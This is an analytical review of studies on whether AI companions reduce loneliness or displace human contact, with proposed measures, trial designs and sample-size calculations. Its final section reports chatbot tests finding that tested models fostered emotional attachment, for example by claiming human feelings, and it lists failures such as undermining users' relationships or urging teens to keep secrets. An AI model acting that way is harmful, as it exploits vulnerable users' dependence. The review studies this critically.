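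Studies with other designs raise similar doubts about lasting benefits. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a two-week trial in which people who gave up AI assistants became less lonely. Hedrih (2026) describes a year-long observational study that linked companionship with chatbots to later loneliness.

### People who are severely isolated

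None of these trials selected people who had spent months shut in at home, and most participants had fairly ordinary social lives. The students in Li's trial were rarely very lonely, according to Petrova. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior researcher, told UBC that students have many chances to meet people and that AI companions might be more valuable to isolated people, such as some elderly adults.

The evidence on lonelier participants is mixed. Sasin's seminar summary, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, reports that the loneliest people in De Freitas's research got the most relief. Part of that pattern could be statistical, since someone who starts at 5 out of 100 cannot fall by 9 points, and people who score unusually high on one measurement tend to score lower on the next. A fair test would compare lonely people who get the chatbot with equally lonely people who do not.

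Guingrich and Graziano identified 31 Replika users who had more loneliness, mental health problems and similar difficulties than the other 47. These 31 reported no greater effect on their social lives, but only a very large difference would have been detectable in groups this small. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people with poorer social health found the AI less engaging but wanted more AI companionship afterwards, possibly because they had fewer other sources of companionship.

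The most encouraging result comes from students in China with severe loneliness. PsyPost reports that those who used Replika were less socially anxious than a group with access to counselling and health events, and less lonely after one, three and five months. Five months is much longer than any of the trials above. The two groups started out equally lonely, but unless the researchers assigned students at random, they could have differed in other ways, such as willingness to try something new. University students also have people nearby whom they can approach once they feel able to.

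Osmonbekov mentions a pilot programme in New York in which nearly 1,000 older adults used a chatbot and reported less loneliness. A decline alone is weak evidence that the chatbot helped, because people in De Freitas's study became less lonely just by answering questions. But Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* uses survey data to link intense use to lower wellbeing among people with small social networks, though the low wellbeing may have come first.

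Even a well-run loneliness trial could miss whether a companion helps people with hikikomori leave home and see others. Some of them are not lonely, and for those who are, momentary relief might make it easier either to try a first outing or to keep staying home. Researchers could test this by recruiting withdrawn people through family support services, randomly offering some of them an AI companion for six months, and recording how often they leave home, whom they see and how lonely they feel.

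## Do AI companions reduce contact with other people?

Few of the loneliness trials recorded how much time participants spent with other people. The French trial did, and participants who talked to AI spent less time with friends and family than the control group did. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) also measured contact with other people, but it had no group without a chatbot.

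Both trials lasted only four weeks. Other researchers have followed users for about a year, analysed what users write online, or blocked AI for people who already relied on it. Some measured contact directly, while others measured only loneliness or wellbeing.

### Loneliness before and after chatbot use

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months. According to Hedrih, 2,149 people answered at least one survey and 979 answered all four. Each time, participants reported how often they had used chatbots socially in the past four months, which included asking for advice on life decisions as well as chatting for company. In each survey, between 26% and 30% had done so.

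The researchers measured loneliness with a single question about how emotionally isolated people felt and a broader scale of social connection.

| Measure | Does loneliness predict later chatbot use? | Does chatbot use predict later loneliness? |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional isolation (one question) | Yes, more isolated people used chatbots more | Yes, isolation rose after use rose |
| Social connection (broader scale) | Yes, less connected people used chatbots more | No significant effect |

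Dunn told the Association for Psychological Science that social connection is part of a fairly stable self-image, which she would not expect chatbot use to change. She said the effect shows up more in feelings of isolation. Her explanation is plausible, but it means the evidence of harm depends on answers to one question. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution about strong conclusions.

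The researchers also asked about break-ups, house moves and other major events that might have caused both loneliness and chatbot use. These events did not predict more chatbot use. People who had been through a break-up felt less connected four months later but did not use chatbots more. Such events are therefore less likely to explain the link between loneliness and chatbot use, though a depression that worsens over several months still could.

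None of these measures shows how often people saw each other. Someone might feel more isolated because they had stopped meeting friends, which would be displacement, or because a chatbot's constant attention made those friends seem distant even though they still met as often.

### Close ties and heavy use

Zhang and colleagues surveyed Character.AI users, asking how many friends and relatives they could talk to about private matters. Users with fewer close ties were more willing to confide in chatbots. They were also more likely to seek companionship from chatbots, by about three percentage points for each standard deviation decrease in close ties.

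Users who mainly wanted companionship from their chatbots scored about half a point lower on wellbeing than other users, on a seven-point scale. The researchers also found lower wellbeing when they identified companionship from users' descriptions of their chatbots, or from the chat histories that 237 users donated.

In the study, the link between using chatbots mainly for companionship and low wellbeing was stronger among people who used chatbots more intensively. The gap widened because heavier users with other main uses had higher wellbeing, by 0.30 points for each standard deviation of extra intensity. For companionship users, the corresponding difference was 0.30 − 0.31, or −0.01, so heavy and light users had about the same wellbeing.

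Companionship users who confided more in chatbots had lower wellbeing (0.08 − 0.38 = −0.30). However, the most personal messages were often about emotional distress, so people may have confided more because they were already distressed.

The study's published estimates differ from Stanford HAI's summary, which states that intense use was associated with poor wellbeing among people with small social networks. The table uses these estimates to compare the wellbeing of four kinds of user with that of an average user, roughly in points on the seven-point scale. "Light" and "few" mean one standard deviation below average, and "heavy" and "many" mean one standard deviation above.

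| | Few close ties | Many close ties |
|---|---|---|
| Light use | −0.87 | +0.37 |
| Heavy use | −0.15 | +0.65 |

People with few close ties had lower wellbeing whether they used chatbots heavily or lightly, but the heavy users among them had higher wellbeing than the light users. Zhang and colleagues note that close ties made less difference to heavy users' wellbeing, and suggest that chatbots may weaken the benefits of friendship. An equally good reading is that chatbots help people with few friends. A third is that the intensity scale partly measures enthusiasm, since it asks whether people are proud to tell others that they use chatbots, and enthusiastic people may be happier in general.

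The table covers every kind of use. For companionship alone, the researchers found no sign that the link with wellbeing depended on how many close ties a person had. The results therefore provide no evidence that AI companions make up for missing friends or do more harm to people who have few.

Not all studies find a negative link. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large study of Japanese adults in which AI companion use was associated with higher wellbeing, most strongly among the loneliest. Neither result shows whether users saw more or fewer people after they started using a companion.

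### Does less time with people explain lower wellbeing?

The same team then surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users for *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) and reached 439 of them again after an average of 12 months. In the second survey, participants reported how much time per day they had spent with others in person over the past week, choosing from six options that ranged from less than 10 minutes to more than three hours.

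The researchers used mediation analysis, which tests whether one thing might affect another by way of a third. Here heavier chatbot use might reduce time with people, and less time with people might reduce wellbeing. If *d* is the association between use and in-person time, and *b* is the association between in-person time and wellbeing, the indirect association is their product:

$$d \times b = -0.17 \times 0.14 \approx -0.02$$

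Someone whose use was one standard deviation above average would be expected to have wellbeing about 0.02 standard deviations lower because they spent less time with people. The results were about the same size for companionship use and for confiding in chatbots.

The paper's estimates do not support its abstract's claim that lower in-person contact "mainly explained" the link between chatbot use and lower wellbeing. The association that remained after the researchers accounted for contact was −0.06, more than twice as large as the part that passed through contact. It was not statistically significant (p = 0.074), but that does not mean it is zero.

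A bigger problem is that the researchers measured chatbot use, time with people and wellbeing in the same follow-up survey, so they had to assume that chatbot use came first. A man who turned to Character.AI after his two closest friends moved away would still fit the displacement model, even though the chatbot did not cause him to see less of them, because the multiplication gives the same result whichever came first.

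The first survey also didn't ask about in-person time, so nobody knows whether it fell. The researchers did have everyone's chatbot use from a year earlier, which would have been a better test because it clearly came before the contact they measured. But their model includes no direct path from earlier use to later contact. Earlier use had no significant direct association with later wellbeing (−0.03) once they accounted for later use.

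About 63% of the original participants did not return, mostly because they had left the website where the researchers had recruited them. Those who returned had been less intensive users at the start and had reported lower wellbeing. The researchers adjusted for these differences, but they still could not measure what happened to the heavy users who dropped out.

The follow-up is more informative about how use develops. About a quarter of those who returned had stopped using chatbots. Among the 331 who continued, the number who described their chatbot as some kind of companion rose from 173 to 217. People who used chatbots more intensively at the start were also more likely to use them for companionship a year later, so someone who starts by playing a fantasy game may come to treat the chatbot more like a friend.

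### Two weeks without AI

Zhao and colleagues chose at random who would go without AI, which avoided the problem of not knowing whether AI use or reduced contact came first. They ran their trial between May and July 2026 and modelled it on the Facebook deactivation experiments. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and would accept $40 a week to give up AI assistants.

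A browser extension blocked 36 AI websites for fourteen days in one group and one day in the other. It also checked participants' ChatGPT histories, which would show any messages sent from a phone. The one-day break meant that both groups had agreed to the same kind of task, which left people in the fourteen-day group with less reason to give the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

The table shows how much more each outcome changed in the two-week group, in standard deviations.

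| Outcome | Difference | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | Yes |
| In-person interaction | +0.18 | Yes |
| Social support | +0.10 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 | No |
| People interacted with each day | +0.15 | Yes |
| Time spent socialising each day | +0.13 | No |
| Time spent working each day | −0.05 | No |

Losing access to AI increased contact with other people and slightly reduced loneliness. It had no significant effect on mood or general wellbeing. Working time did not change detectably, so people do not seem to have made time for others by working less.

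The loneliness result is the less certain of the two main findings. A rough calculation from its p-value (0.028) puts the effect plausibly between 0.01 and 0.19 standard deviations, so it could be tiny. The increase in contact is more convincing because participants reported it in both the main surveys and short daily ones. Over the two weeks, the gap between the groups also widened, both in how many people they interacted with and in how much time they spent socialising.

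Two weeks after the trial, 442 people answered another survey. Those who had gone without AI for longer were still 0.16 standard deviations less lonely than the others. They also said they were using AI less, so some may have kept their new habits. But ChatGPT records from the 326 people who shared them showed no significant difference in use.

The trial has some weaknesses. Participants knew whether they had given up AI and reported their own social lives, so their expectations may have influenced their answers. More people completed the final survey in the two-week group (86%) than in the one-day group (74%). If people in the one-day group stopped answering because they were busy with friends, those who remained would be less sociable than the full group, and the effect of blocking AI would look too large. Zhao and colleagues got similar results after reweighting the data to account for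 dropout, which is reassuring, although reweighting can only adjust for differences they measured.

Even so, this is the strongest causal evidence of displacement among the studies of existing users. The researchers assigned people at random, so neither compensation nor a common cause would explain why the group without AI saw more people. They also measured contact itself, which Folk and Dunn did not.

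### Asking a person instead of a chatbot

The trial mostly covers practical use of AI. When asked what they used ChatGPT for most often, 84.4% of participants named productivity. Only 3.2% of the collected conversations were about relationships or personal reflection, and a fifth of participants had never used AI for social purposes.

People often ask each other for help with practical tasks, so using AI for those tasks can displace human contact. A woman who wants to make her aunt's lentil soup can phone her aunt or ask ChatGPT. If she phones, she may also hear about a cousin's new job and get an invitation to lunch. ChatGPT gives her only the recipe, and she may not notice that she has missed anything.

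In 7.7% of their written answers, people in the two-week group mentioned asking others for something they would otherwise have asked AI for, such as recipes from relatives or ideas from colleagues. They described seeking more interaction in general in 18.8% of answers, and having more free time or fewer distractions in 9.2%. In 42.3%, they said they noticed little or no change in their social lives.

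The fall in loneliness after people lost access to AI was larger among those who had started using ChatGPT earlier, but it was unrelated to how much time people usually spent on AI each day. If AI displaced contact simply by taking up time, the heaviest daily users should have benefited most from losing it. The results fit better with a gradual change in whom people ask for help. This comparison is not randomised, though, and people who opened accounts early may differ from others in many ways.

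The results may not apply to companions. Someone who gives up ChatGPT for two weeks can usually ask a colleague for answers instead, but someone who gives up a companion also loses company and may have nobody else to provide it. Blocking Replika could therefore lead one user to call her sister and leave another with no one to talk to.

### What people write and what they imagine

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, looked for changes in people who had chosen to use a companion. They identified 3,451 Reddit users who wrote about "my Replika" or "my Rep" and collected everything they posted in the year before and the year after they first appeared on a Replika forum. They compared these users with people who posted about other AI chatbots, about voice assistants such as Alexa, or about neither.

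The researchers matched Replika users with people who had similar posting habits, vocabulary and signs of distress before that date. They then used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change among Replika users. As an invented example, suppose the share of posts that sound lonely rises from 4% to 7% among Replika users and from 4% to 5% in the comparison group. The estimated effect is 3 − 1, or 2 percentage points.

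Over time, Replika users posted more about relationships, but they also used more language about grief, loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. This is a warning sign because the researchers compared users' posts with their own earlier ones, rather than relying on their memory of how they had felt.

However, the two years are hard to compare because only the second, which begins with a user's first post on a Replika forum, can include posts from such forums. A user who explains there why he downloaded the app will probably write about being lonely, even if he is no lonelier than before. The researchers also selected users from posts dating from January 2023 onward, and Replika removed erotic role play that February, so some of the grief may have been about the app.

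People may also start using Replika because something has just gone wrong. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* notes that interviewed users often turned to companions during loneliness, grief or the breakdown of a relationship. Matching people on a year of posts would not account for a very recent breakup. Reddit posts also don't show how often someone sees friends, so the study is better evidence about distress than about whether companions replace human contact.

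Another approach is to ask people to imagine using a companion. *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections* (Petrova, 2026) describes two such experiments by Gupta, Saxena and Kataria, published in *Psychology & Marketing*. In the first, 167 university students read about a chatbot that was either emotionally intelligent or fairly robotic. Those who imagined the emotionally intelligent one expected to feel better but to be less interested in seeing people. A feeling of closeness to the chatbot accounted for both results.

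In the second experiment, some of the 350 students watched a video and imagined the chatbot sitting beside them in augmented reality, which adds digital images to a view of the real room. They reported more closeness, greater psychological benefits and a larger drop in their wish for offline relationships.

These experiments show how students think a caring chatbot would affect them, but no student actually turned down an invitation or lost touch with a friend. The students may just have found it reasonable that a person with a devoted chatbot would go out less. When Kirk and colleagues gave people real chatbots for a month, the warmer ones made almost no difference to social health, which is a good reason to doubt that real effects would be as large as the students imagined.

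### Users who gained confidence with people

Some users say companions have helped them interact with other people. When Zhang and colleagues asked Character.AI users how chatbots had affected their lives, one wrote that they had become "better at social interaction in awkward situations". Another used characters to prepare for role-playing games, which made the games more fun for the human players too. Yuan and colleagues interviewed 18 companion users, who also described rehearsing social situations and gaining confidence.

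Others on Character.AI described the opposite. One wrote, "I do not talk to my husband anymore". Another felt more introverted because chatbots had "taken care of some of my need to communicate with real people". The second account is close to Gardner and colleagues' idea of a social snack, and here the snack did reduce the user's need for contact with other people.

These answers show that both experiences occur, but not how common either is. The researchers asked everyone for both a positive and a negative effect, which encourages people to think of one of each. Users may also misjudge the app's effect. The woman who stopped talking to her husband may have had little to say to him before she started using the app, and someone who feels more confident may still stay at home.

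In a 2026 study described by the Association for Psychological Science, Maheshka, Folk and Dunn asked people to think of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half prepared for it with AI, while the others talked to AI about something irrelevant. Those who had prepared were more likely to have the conversation. This is good evidence that AI can lead to human contact when the user has a particular person in mind, but it does not show that months of open-ended chat would do the same.

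### Which explanation fits best?

The surveys most consistently support compensation. Lonelier people went on to use chatbots more on both of Folk and Dunn's measures, and Character.AI users with few close ties were more likely to want companionship. Lacking a partner seems to matter less. Break-ups did not lead to more chatbot use, and single people on Character.AI were slightly less likely than people in relationships to use chatbots mainly for companionship. People may be making up for having no one to confide in, which can be true of married people too.

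The idea that AI use displaces contact with other people has better experimental support. Contact rose when Zhao and colleagues took AI away, and fell when the French researchers asked people to have personal conversations with AI. The second result is more relevant to companions, although the participants had not sought out a companion themselves. The trials differed in country, kind of use and whether they removed or added AI, so the same flaw is unlikely to have produced both results. The effects on the average person were probably small.

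The surveys of Character.AI users add little evidence that companions displace human contact, because a common cause such as worsening depression would produce the same associations. The two trials show that, for AI use in general, a common cause cannot be the whole explanation, but no experiment has had people who chose an AI companion for company stop using it.

None of the year-long studies found that companion use increased contact on average. It may still increase contact for a minority of users, which the averages would hide. Even in the trial by Zhao and colleagues, where most people used AI for practical tasks, 8.8% of the written answers from the two-week group described worse or mixed social interactions without AI.

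## How should the social harm of AI companions be measured?

Zhao and colleagues asked participants whom they had seen, which is how they found that people saw more of each other without AI. Companies can more easily collect other figures, such as how long people use a companion, how they rate it and how they feel after a conversation. None of these shows whether users have lost touch with anyone.

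### Why time, ratings and mood mislead

Usage logs don't show whether an hour a day with an AI companion replaced an hour with a husband or an hour of television. *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship* (Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2025) surveyed 404 people who used companion chatbots at least once a week. Frequency of use had no significant correlation with loneliness, and session length did not directly predict loneliness after controlling for factors such as personality, social network and problematic use. One survey can't establish causation, but this one suggests that hours of use alone are a poor way to identify users in trouble.

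What people neglect for a companion is a more informative measure of harm than how much they use it. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers who relied too heavily on companions, defines dependence by what became less important than the chatbot, not simply by frequency of use. By that standard, a girl who chats for two hours after a day with her friends may be less dependent than one who skips band practice to chat for 40 minutes.

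User ratings can be a misleading measure of social harm. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, people preferred friendlier models, especially at first, but didn't find them more helpful or become less lonely from using them. Companies typically train models on ratings of single conversations, so they collect ratings when ratings are most misleading. A user who has stopped seeing friends might also rate a companion highly because it is the only company they have left.

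Mood has the same weakness. The friendlier models in that trial left people about 2.5 points more cheerful on a 100-point scale, and this benefit shrank over the month. Elizabeth Dunn told the Association for Psychological Science that feeling good in the moment is "the easy thing to test". Better mood can even reinforce avoidance. Someone who skips a party to talk to a companion may feel relieved, and that relief is thought to keep people avoiding parties.

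Researchers still need usage data to know how much exposure each person had. The mistake is to treat exposure as the outcome.

### Six measures of a user's life

A better assessment would combine several outcomes, because each one misses somebody.

| Outcome | Established scale or method | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | UCLA Loneliness Scale (20 items, or 8 in a short version) | People who are isolated but content |
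| Network size | Lubben Social Network Scale (6 items) | Friends who still meet, but less often |
| In-person contact | Daily surveys of minutes and number of people | Whether the contact was welcome or any good |
| Functioning | Work and Social Adjustment Scale (5 items) | Problems the person does not notice or blames on something else |
| Distress | Patient Health Questionnaire (9 items on depression) | People who have withdrawn and feel fine |
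| Attempts at contact | Daily count of calls, messages and invitations, with the Liebowitz Social Anxiety Scale for avoidance | Whether anybody replied |

A student who has stopped attending lectures but says he is happy might score low on scales for loneliness and distress, though his attendance record would show the problem. A translator who enjoys working alone might have few contacts but no trouble with work, friends or mood.

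AI companions make loneliness scores harder to interpret. The short UCLA scale includes the statement "I lack companionship". A man who talks to Replika every night might reasonably disagree with it, so his score could improve without any change in his relationships with people. Researchers could avoid this by telling participants to answer only about people, or by asking about people and chatbots separately.

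Results can also depend on whether a study uses a single question or a multi-question scale, as they did in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* A single question may pick up a change that a scale with many stable self-descriptions would dilute, but it is more easily skewed by a bad day or an unusual reading of the wording. The two measures also cover somewhat different things, so neither result invalidates the other.

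Researchers should use both measures and choose the main one before seeing the results. If they test two independent measures at the usual 5% threshold and report whichever is significant, they have nearly a 10% chance of a false positive. The chance is somewhat lower if the measures are related, but researchers would be just as tempted to report only the significant one.

Combining loneliness and social network size into one score can hide changes in both. Kirk and colleagues combined them because answers to the two scales were closely related at the start of their trial. But if a companion made users less lonely and also led them to keep up with fewer friends, the combined score might not change, while separate scores would show both effects.

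The Lubben scale measures how many relatives and friends a person hears from at least once a month, can confide in and can ask for help. A woman who used to see two friends every week and now sees them once a month would get the same score. Daily surveys would show the difference. Zhang and colleagues asked Character.AI users about in-person time over the past week, but their highest option was more than three hours a day, so their survey could not have detected a fall from six hours to four.

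MacLellan and Takano send short surveys several times a day, so people have to remember only a few hours instead of a week. The surveys also cover whether people want more contact. But frequent questions are tiring and may make people think more about their social lives, so every group in a trial should get the same questions.

Functioning is easy to overlook. Zhao and colleagues recorded how long people worked and what kind of work they did, but used no scale to measure whether they were coping with it. Someone who spent eight hours at a desk and finished nothing would have looked unaffected. The Work and Social Adjustment Scale covers work, home, leisure and close relationships, but it asks people how much a particular problem has impaired them. A user who doesn't think the companion is a problem could score zero. School attendance, missed shifts and a relative's account would help check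 the answers.

Attempts at contact should be measured separately from contact itself, because contact depends on two people. A man who texts three friends and gets no reply has seen nobody that day, but he has done something that a withdrawn person often finds hard. No standard scale counts such attempts. The Liebowitz scale comes closest. It rates how much people fear and avoid 24 situations, but someone who reports seldom avoiding parties may still not have gone to one all year.

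### Pleasure in company, online and offline

Someone might make fewer attempts to socialize because of social anhedonia, meaning they no longer enjoy company. Chan, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting Social Anhedonia* that existing questionnaires are out of date because they mostly cover face-to-face situations. On these questionnaires, a person who dreads dinner with colleagues but loves talking to friends in an online game would score about the same as a person who enjoys neither.

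Chan and colleagues propose measuring social pleasure online and offline, and comparing how people respond to humans and to AI. Researchers could, for example, give people the same praise from a person and from a chatbot. Chan and colleagues also want surveys during daily life, and virtual reality tasks that resemble real encounters more closely than a picture of a smiling face. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how well reactions in virtual reality match behaviour outside it.

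The proposal would help measure the social harm of AI companions if researchers scored time with people and time with chatbots separately. Suppose a user's enjoyment of time with friends falls from 7 to 4 out of 10 while her enjoyment of a chatbot rises from 4 to 7. Her average is still 5.5, but she may soon stop accepting her friends' invitations.

Chan and colleagues' new framework defines social anhedonia as avoiding online or face-to-face interaction, which seems a step backwards because people also avoid company for reasons other than a lack of pleasure in it. A shy man may stay away from a party he would have enjoyed, while a woman who doesn't enjoy parties may go to please her sister. Asking separately about pleasure and attendance, as MacLellan and Takano's surveys do, would distinguish these cases.

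### The displacement ratio

No established scale measures how much human contact a companion replaces. A simple calculation, which could be called the displacement ratio, would fill the gap:

$$R = \frac{P_0 - P_1}{C}$$

Here *P*₀ is the minutes a day someone would spend with people if they had no AI companion, *P*₁ is the minutes they spend with people when they have one, and *C* is the minutes they spend with the companion. Suppose a user talks to a companion for 60 minutes a day, and would otherwise have spent 45 of those minutes watching television, 10 sleeping and 5 with other people. The ratio is 5 ÷ 60, or about 0.08.

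Losing 5 minutes of human contact a day may be harmless for someone who spends three hours a day with people, since it is less than 3% of the total, but it is half the total for someone who has only 10 minutes. Researchers should report the share of contact lost, (*P*₀ − *P*₁) ÷ *P*₀, alongside the ratio.

The ratio is negative when contact rises. If an hour with a companion led a user to spend 15 extra minutes on the phone to a friend, the ratio would be −0.25. It can also exceed 1, as when a woman spends two minutes getting a recipe from ChatGPT instead of 20 minutes on the phone to her aunt, which gives a ratio of 10. This variation may be one reason why, in Zhao and colleagues' trial, the time people usually spent on AI did not predict how much less lonely they became without it.

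*P*₀ is hard to measure because nobody can observe the same week with and without a companion, and people can only guess what they would otherwise have done. A randomized trial can estimate the ratio for a group. If people randomly assigned a companion used one for 30 more minutes a day than the control group and spent 3 fewer minutes with other people, the ratio would be 0.10. That figure is still an average, and it gives a minute with a cashier the same weight as a minute with a sister.

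### When an average of zero hides harm

Suppose a companion gives 80% of users 5 more minutes of human contact a day and costs the other 20% of users 20 minutes. The average change is:

$$0.8 \times 5 + 0.2 \times (-20) = 0$$

A trial that reported only the average change in contact could find no effect even if 200 of its 1,000 users each lost more than two hours of contact a week. Researchers can't identify those 200 by looking for people whose contact fell, because some people's contact falls in any month. They can instead compare how many people in each group go several days without seeing anyone. They can also decide in advance which users to examine separately, such as those who live alone or have few friends.

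Liu and colleagues give some reason to expect such differences. They sorted their 404 users into seven profiles and found that people with similar usage could have very different social lives. Some reported more confidence, while others were at risk of further isolation. The profiles came from one survey and might not reappear in another sample, so they are better used as hypotheses for a trial than as predictions about a particular user.

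Risk may also vary with the role a companion plays. *Frictionless Love* (Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to find 8,207 interactions with companions in posts from seven Reddit communities. It grouped the companions into ten roles and looked for six signs of behavioural addiction, including using the companion to change one's mood and failing to quit.

Companions in the role of coach were most associated with disruption to daily life, such as damaged relationships or trouble at work. Such disruption appeared in 25% of interactions with coaches, 19% with guardians and 17% with friends. Soulmates and romantic partners were more associated with the companion dominating a person's thoughts and behaviour. Because friends were much more common than coaches, they accounted for more of the disruption overall, with roughly 500 interactions compared with 270 for coaches.

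These percentages are not rates of addiction. People who post about their companions are probably more involved with them than most users, and someone may look for a coach because work is already going badly. The model also inferred the signs from very little evidence. One person wrote that sending a companion a picture of a burrito had left them blushing and distracted at work. The researchers give this as an example of two signs, but an ordinary crush could equally cause the same reaction. In a check against human judgements of 40 interactions, the model was right about the signs 80% of the time.

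The result is still a good reason to record what a companion is for. A study limited to romantic apps would miss a man who asks an AI coach to settle every decision and no longer talks to his wife about any of them. A companion's role can also change, so researchers should ask about it more than once.

### Does counting contact assume that people are better?

Some users may be better off with less human contact. A teenager who talks to a chatbot instead of classmates who bully her spends less time with people but gets some relief from the bullying. A man whose illness keeps him at home may value his AI companion greatly, and it seems patronising to call him harmed because the companion isn't human.

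This objection is a good reason not to treat every lost minute of contact as harm, but it does not show that researchers should stop counting those minutes. The teenager's distress should fall as her contact falls, and researchers would see that in the other measures. They can also use daily surveys to ask people whether they wanted the contact they had and whether they wanted more. As with hikikomori, time alone is a concern only when it comes with distress or lost functioning.

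Another reason to count contact is that its loss affects people other than the user. Zhang and colleagues point out that when users turn from friends and family to a companion, those people lose company and support too. The woman who gets her recipe from ChatGPT instead of her aunt may be no worse off, but her aunt has lost a phone call. A questionnaire given only to the woman won't detect that loss, so a study could ask each participant to name a friend or relative and survey that person as well.

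Whether a conversation with a machine can be worth as much as one with a friend is partly a question of values, so comparing the time spent on each cannot settle it. Measuring loneliness, distress and contact with other people separately at least lets people who disagree use the same results. Those who care only about how users feel can look at the first two, while those who think friendship matters in itself can also look at contact.

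### A trial that could separate the four explanations

AI companion use might displace human contact, stimulate it, compensate for its absence, or merely share a cause with withdrawal. To find out which, researchers would have to independently vary people's access to a companion and the amount of human company they have.

Researchers could recruit people who already use a companion for company and randomly assign them to four groups. Two groups would keep using the companion and two would pause it for a month. Within each pair, one group would also get regular calls from a trained volunteer. These calls should not count as contact in the results, because they would make the groups that received them appear more sociable regardless of how much other contact they had.

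| Explanation | If people pause the companion | If people get human company | In the daily reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | Contact rises | No clear prediction | Contact falls after heavier use |
| Stimulation | Contact falls | No clear prediction | Contact rises after heavier use |
| Compensation | Contact stays about the same | Companion use falls | Use rises after contact falls |
| Common cause | Contact stays about the same | Companion use stays about the same | Use and withdrawal both rise after another problem worsens |

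The volunteers' calls let researchers distinguish compensation from a common cause. Because calls take up time that people might otherwise spend with a companion, researchers should check whether companion use also falls on days without a call. If use doesn't fall, a common cause becomes more likely, and daily questions about sleep, mood, money and family arguments could suggest what it is. Proving it would require another trial that treated the suspected cause, such as depression.

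A month may be too short for a friendship to lapse, and few people would agree to give up a companion for much longer. A second trial should therefore offer companions to people who do not have one, with a control group that waits six months for access. Both trials should follow participants for at least six months, the period that most definitions of hikikomori require.

Usage logs are essential. At Zhao and colleagues' follow-up, the groups differed by 0.43 standard deviations in self-reported time spent on AI, but by only 0.11 in the ChatGPT records that some participants shared. Logs also show whether people in a control group have started using an AI companion elsewhere. A similar problem ruined the 1990s trial of home internet access.

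Some participants told to stay off AI will use it anyway. In the two-week group, 81% of those who finished had fully abstained, compared with 92% of the one-day group. Leaving out those who used AI would compare the most disciplined people in one group with nearly everyone in the other. The main analysis should therefore keep all participants in their assigned groups.

Researchers should plan for dropout from the start, because people who withdraw from others may also stop answering surveys. If the 80% who stayed in a study gained 5 minutes of contact a day and the 20% who left lost 20 minutes, the study would report an average gain of 5 minutes when the true average change was zero. Researchers could pay more for the final survey, offer a two-minute version and ask permission to contact a relative. They should also report how badly the missing people would have to be doing to overturn the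 result.

Pausing a companion could hurt someone who has nobody else to talk to. People at high risk should not take part in the pause, and all participants should be able to restart their companion without losing payment. The trial that offers new access is a safer way to study the most isolated people.

### How many people would it need?

The effects of AI on loneliness and contact seem to be around 0.1 standard deviations, which takes a large study to detect. For a simple comparison of two groups, the number of people needed in each is:

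$$n = \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2}$$

Here *d* is the size of the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for significance, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. With *d* = 0.1, a study needs about 1,570 people in each group. If a fifth are expected to drop out, researchers have to recruit about 1,960 per group.

Surveying the same people repeatedly reduces the number. Much of the variation in loneliness comes from stable differences between people, and a survey before the trial lets researchers account for these. Several later surveys also average out good and bad weeks. With one survey beforehand and *m* surveys afterwards, the number becomes:

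$$n_m = n\left(\frac{1 + (m-1)r}{m} - r^2\right)$$

Here *r* is the correlation between any two surveys of the same person, which the formula assumes is always the same.

| Surveys | People per group if *r* = 0.5 | People per group if *r* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| One, at the end | 1,570 | 1,570 |
| One before and one after | 1,180 | 800 |
| One before and four after | 590 | 450 |

Averaging the follow-up surveys helps only if the effect is about the same in all of them. If friendships took six months to fade, including the first month's results in the average would understate the harm.

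Zhao and colleagues' trial shows how much repeated surveys can help. They recruited enough people to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, but the effect on loneliness turned out to be about 0.10. Simply comparing the 500 people who finished would have given them about a 20% chance of detecting an effect that small. Judging from the precision of their result, their repeated surveys and statistical adjustments raised this to about 60%, which still leaves about a 40% chance of missing the effect.

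Isolated people need a separate sample size calculation. In Gallup's survey, about 7% of young people had no close friend they saw in person. A trial with 1,570 people in each group would include only about 110 such people per group, so a simple comparison could reliably detect only effects of about 0.38 standard deviations or larger. Researchers would have to recruit isolated people deliberately, for example through the family support services that withdrawn people's parents already use.

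### Tests that score the chatbot

A trial like this would take more than a year, and companies release new models much faster than that. Researchers have therefore built quicker tests of what chatbots write. For *INTIMA*, Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) used 53 Reddit posts about emotional experiences with AI to develop 368 messages that a user might send, such as one telling the chatbot that only it understands them. Another language model labels whether each reply reinforces companionship, such as by claiming human feelings, or maintains boundaries, such as by suggesting that the user talk to a friend. All four models they tested reinforced companionship more often than they maintained boundaries.

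*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) includes a test of emotional dependence with more specific criteria. For example, a chatbot fails if it undermines the user's other relationships or encourages a teenager to keep secrets from parents. The test covers adult and teenage users separately, which is useful because the same affectionate reply may be more worrying when the user is 14.

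A single reply can't show what happens as a conversation becomes more intimate. In *CoMPASS*, Singh, Keavney and colleagues (2026) had a language model play four users, including a recently widowed retiree, in conversations of up to 12 exchanges. In some conversations the simulated user became steadily more attached or dependent, or treated the chatbot more and more like a person, while in others the user did none of this. They produced 800 conversations with eight models, and two other AI systems scored every reply.

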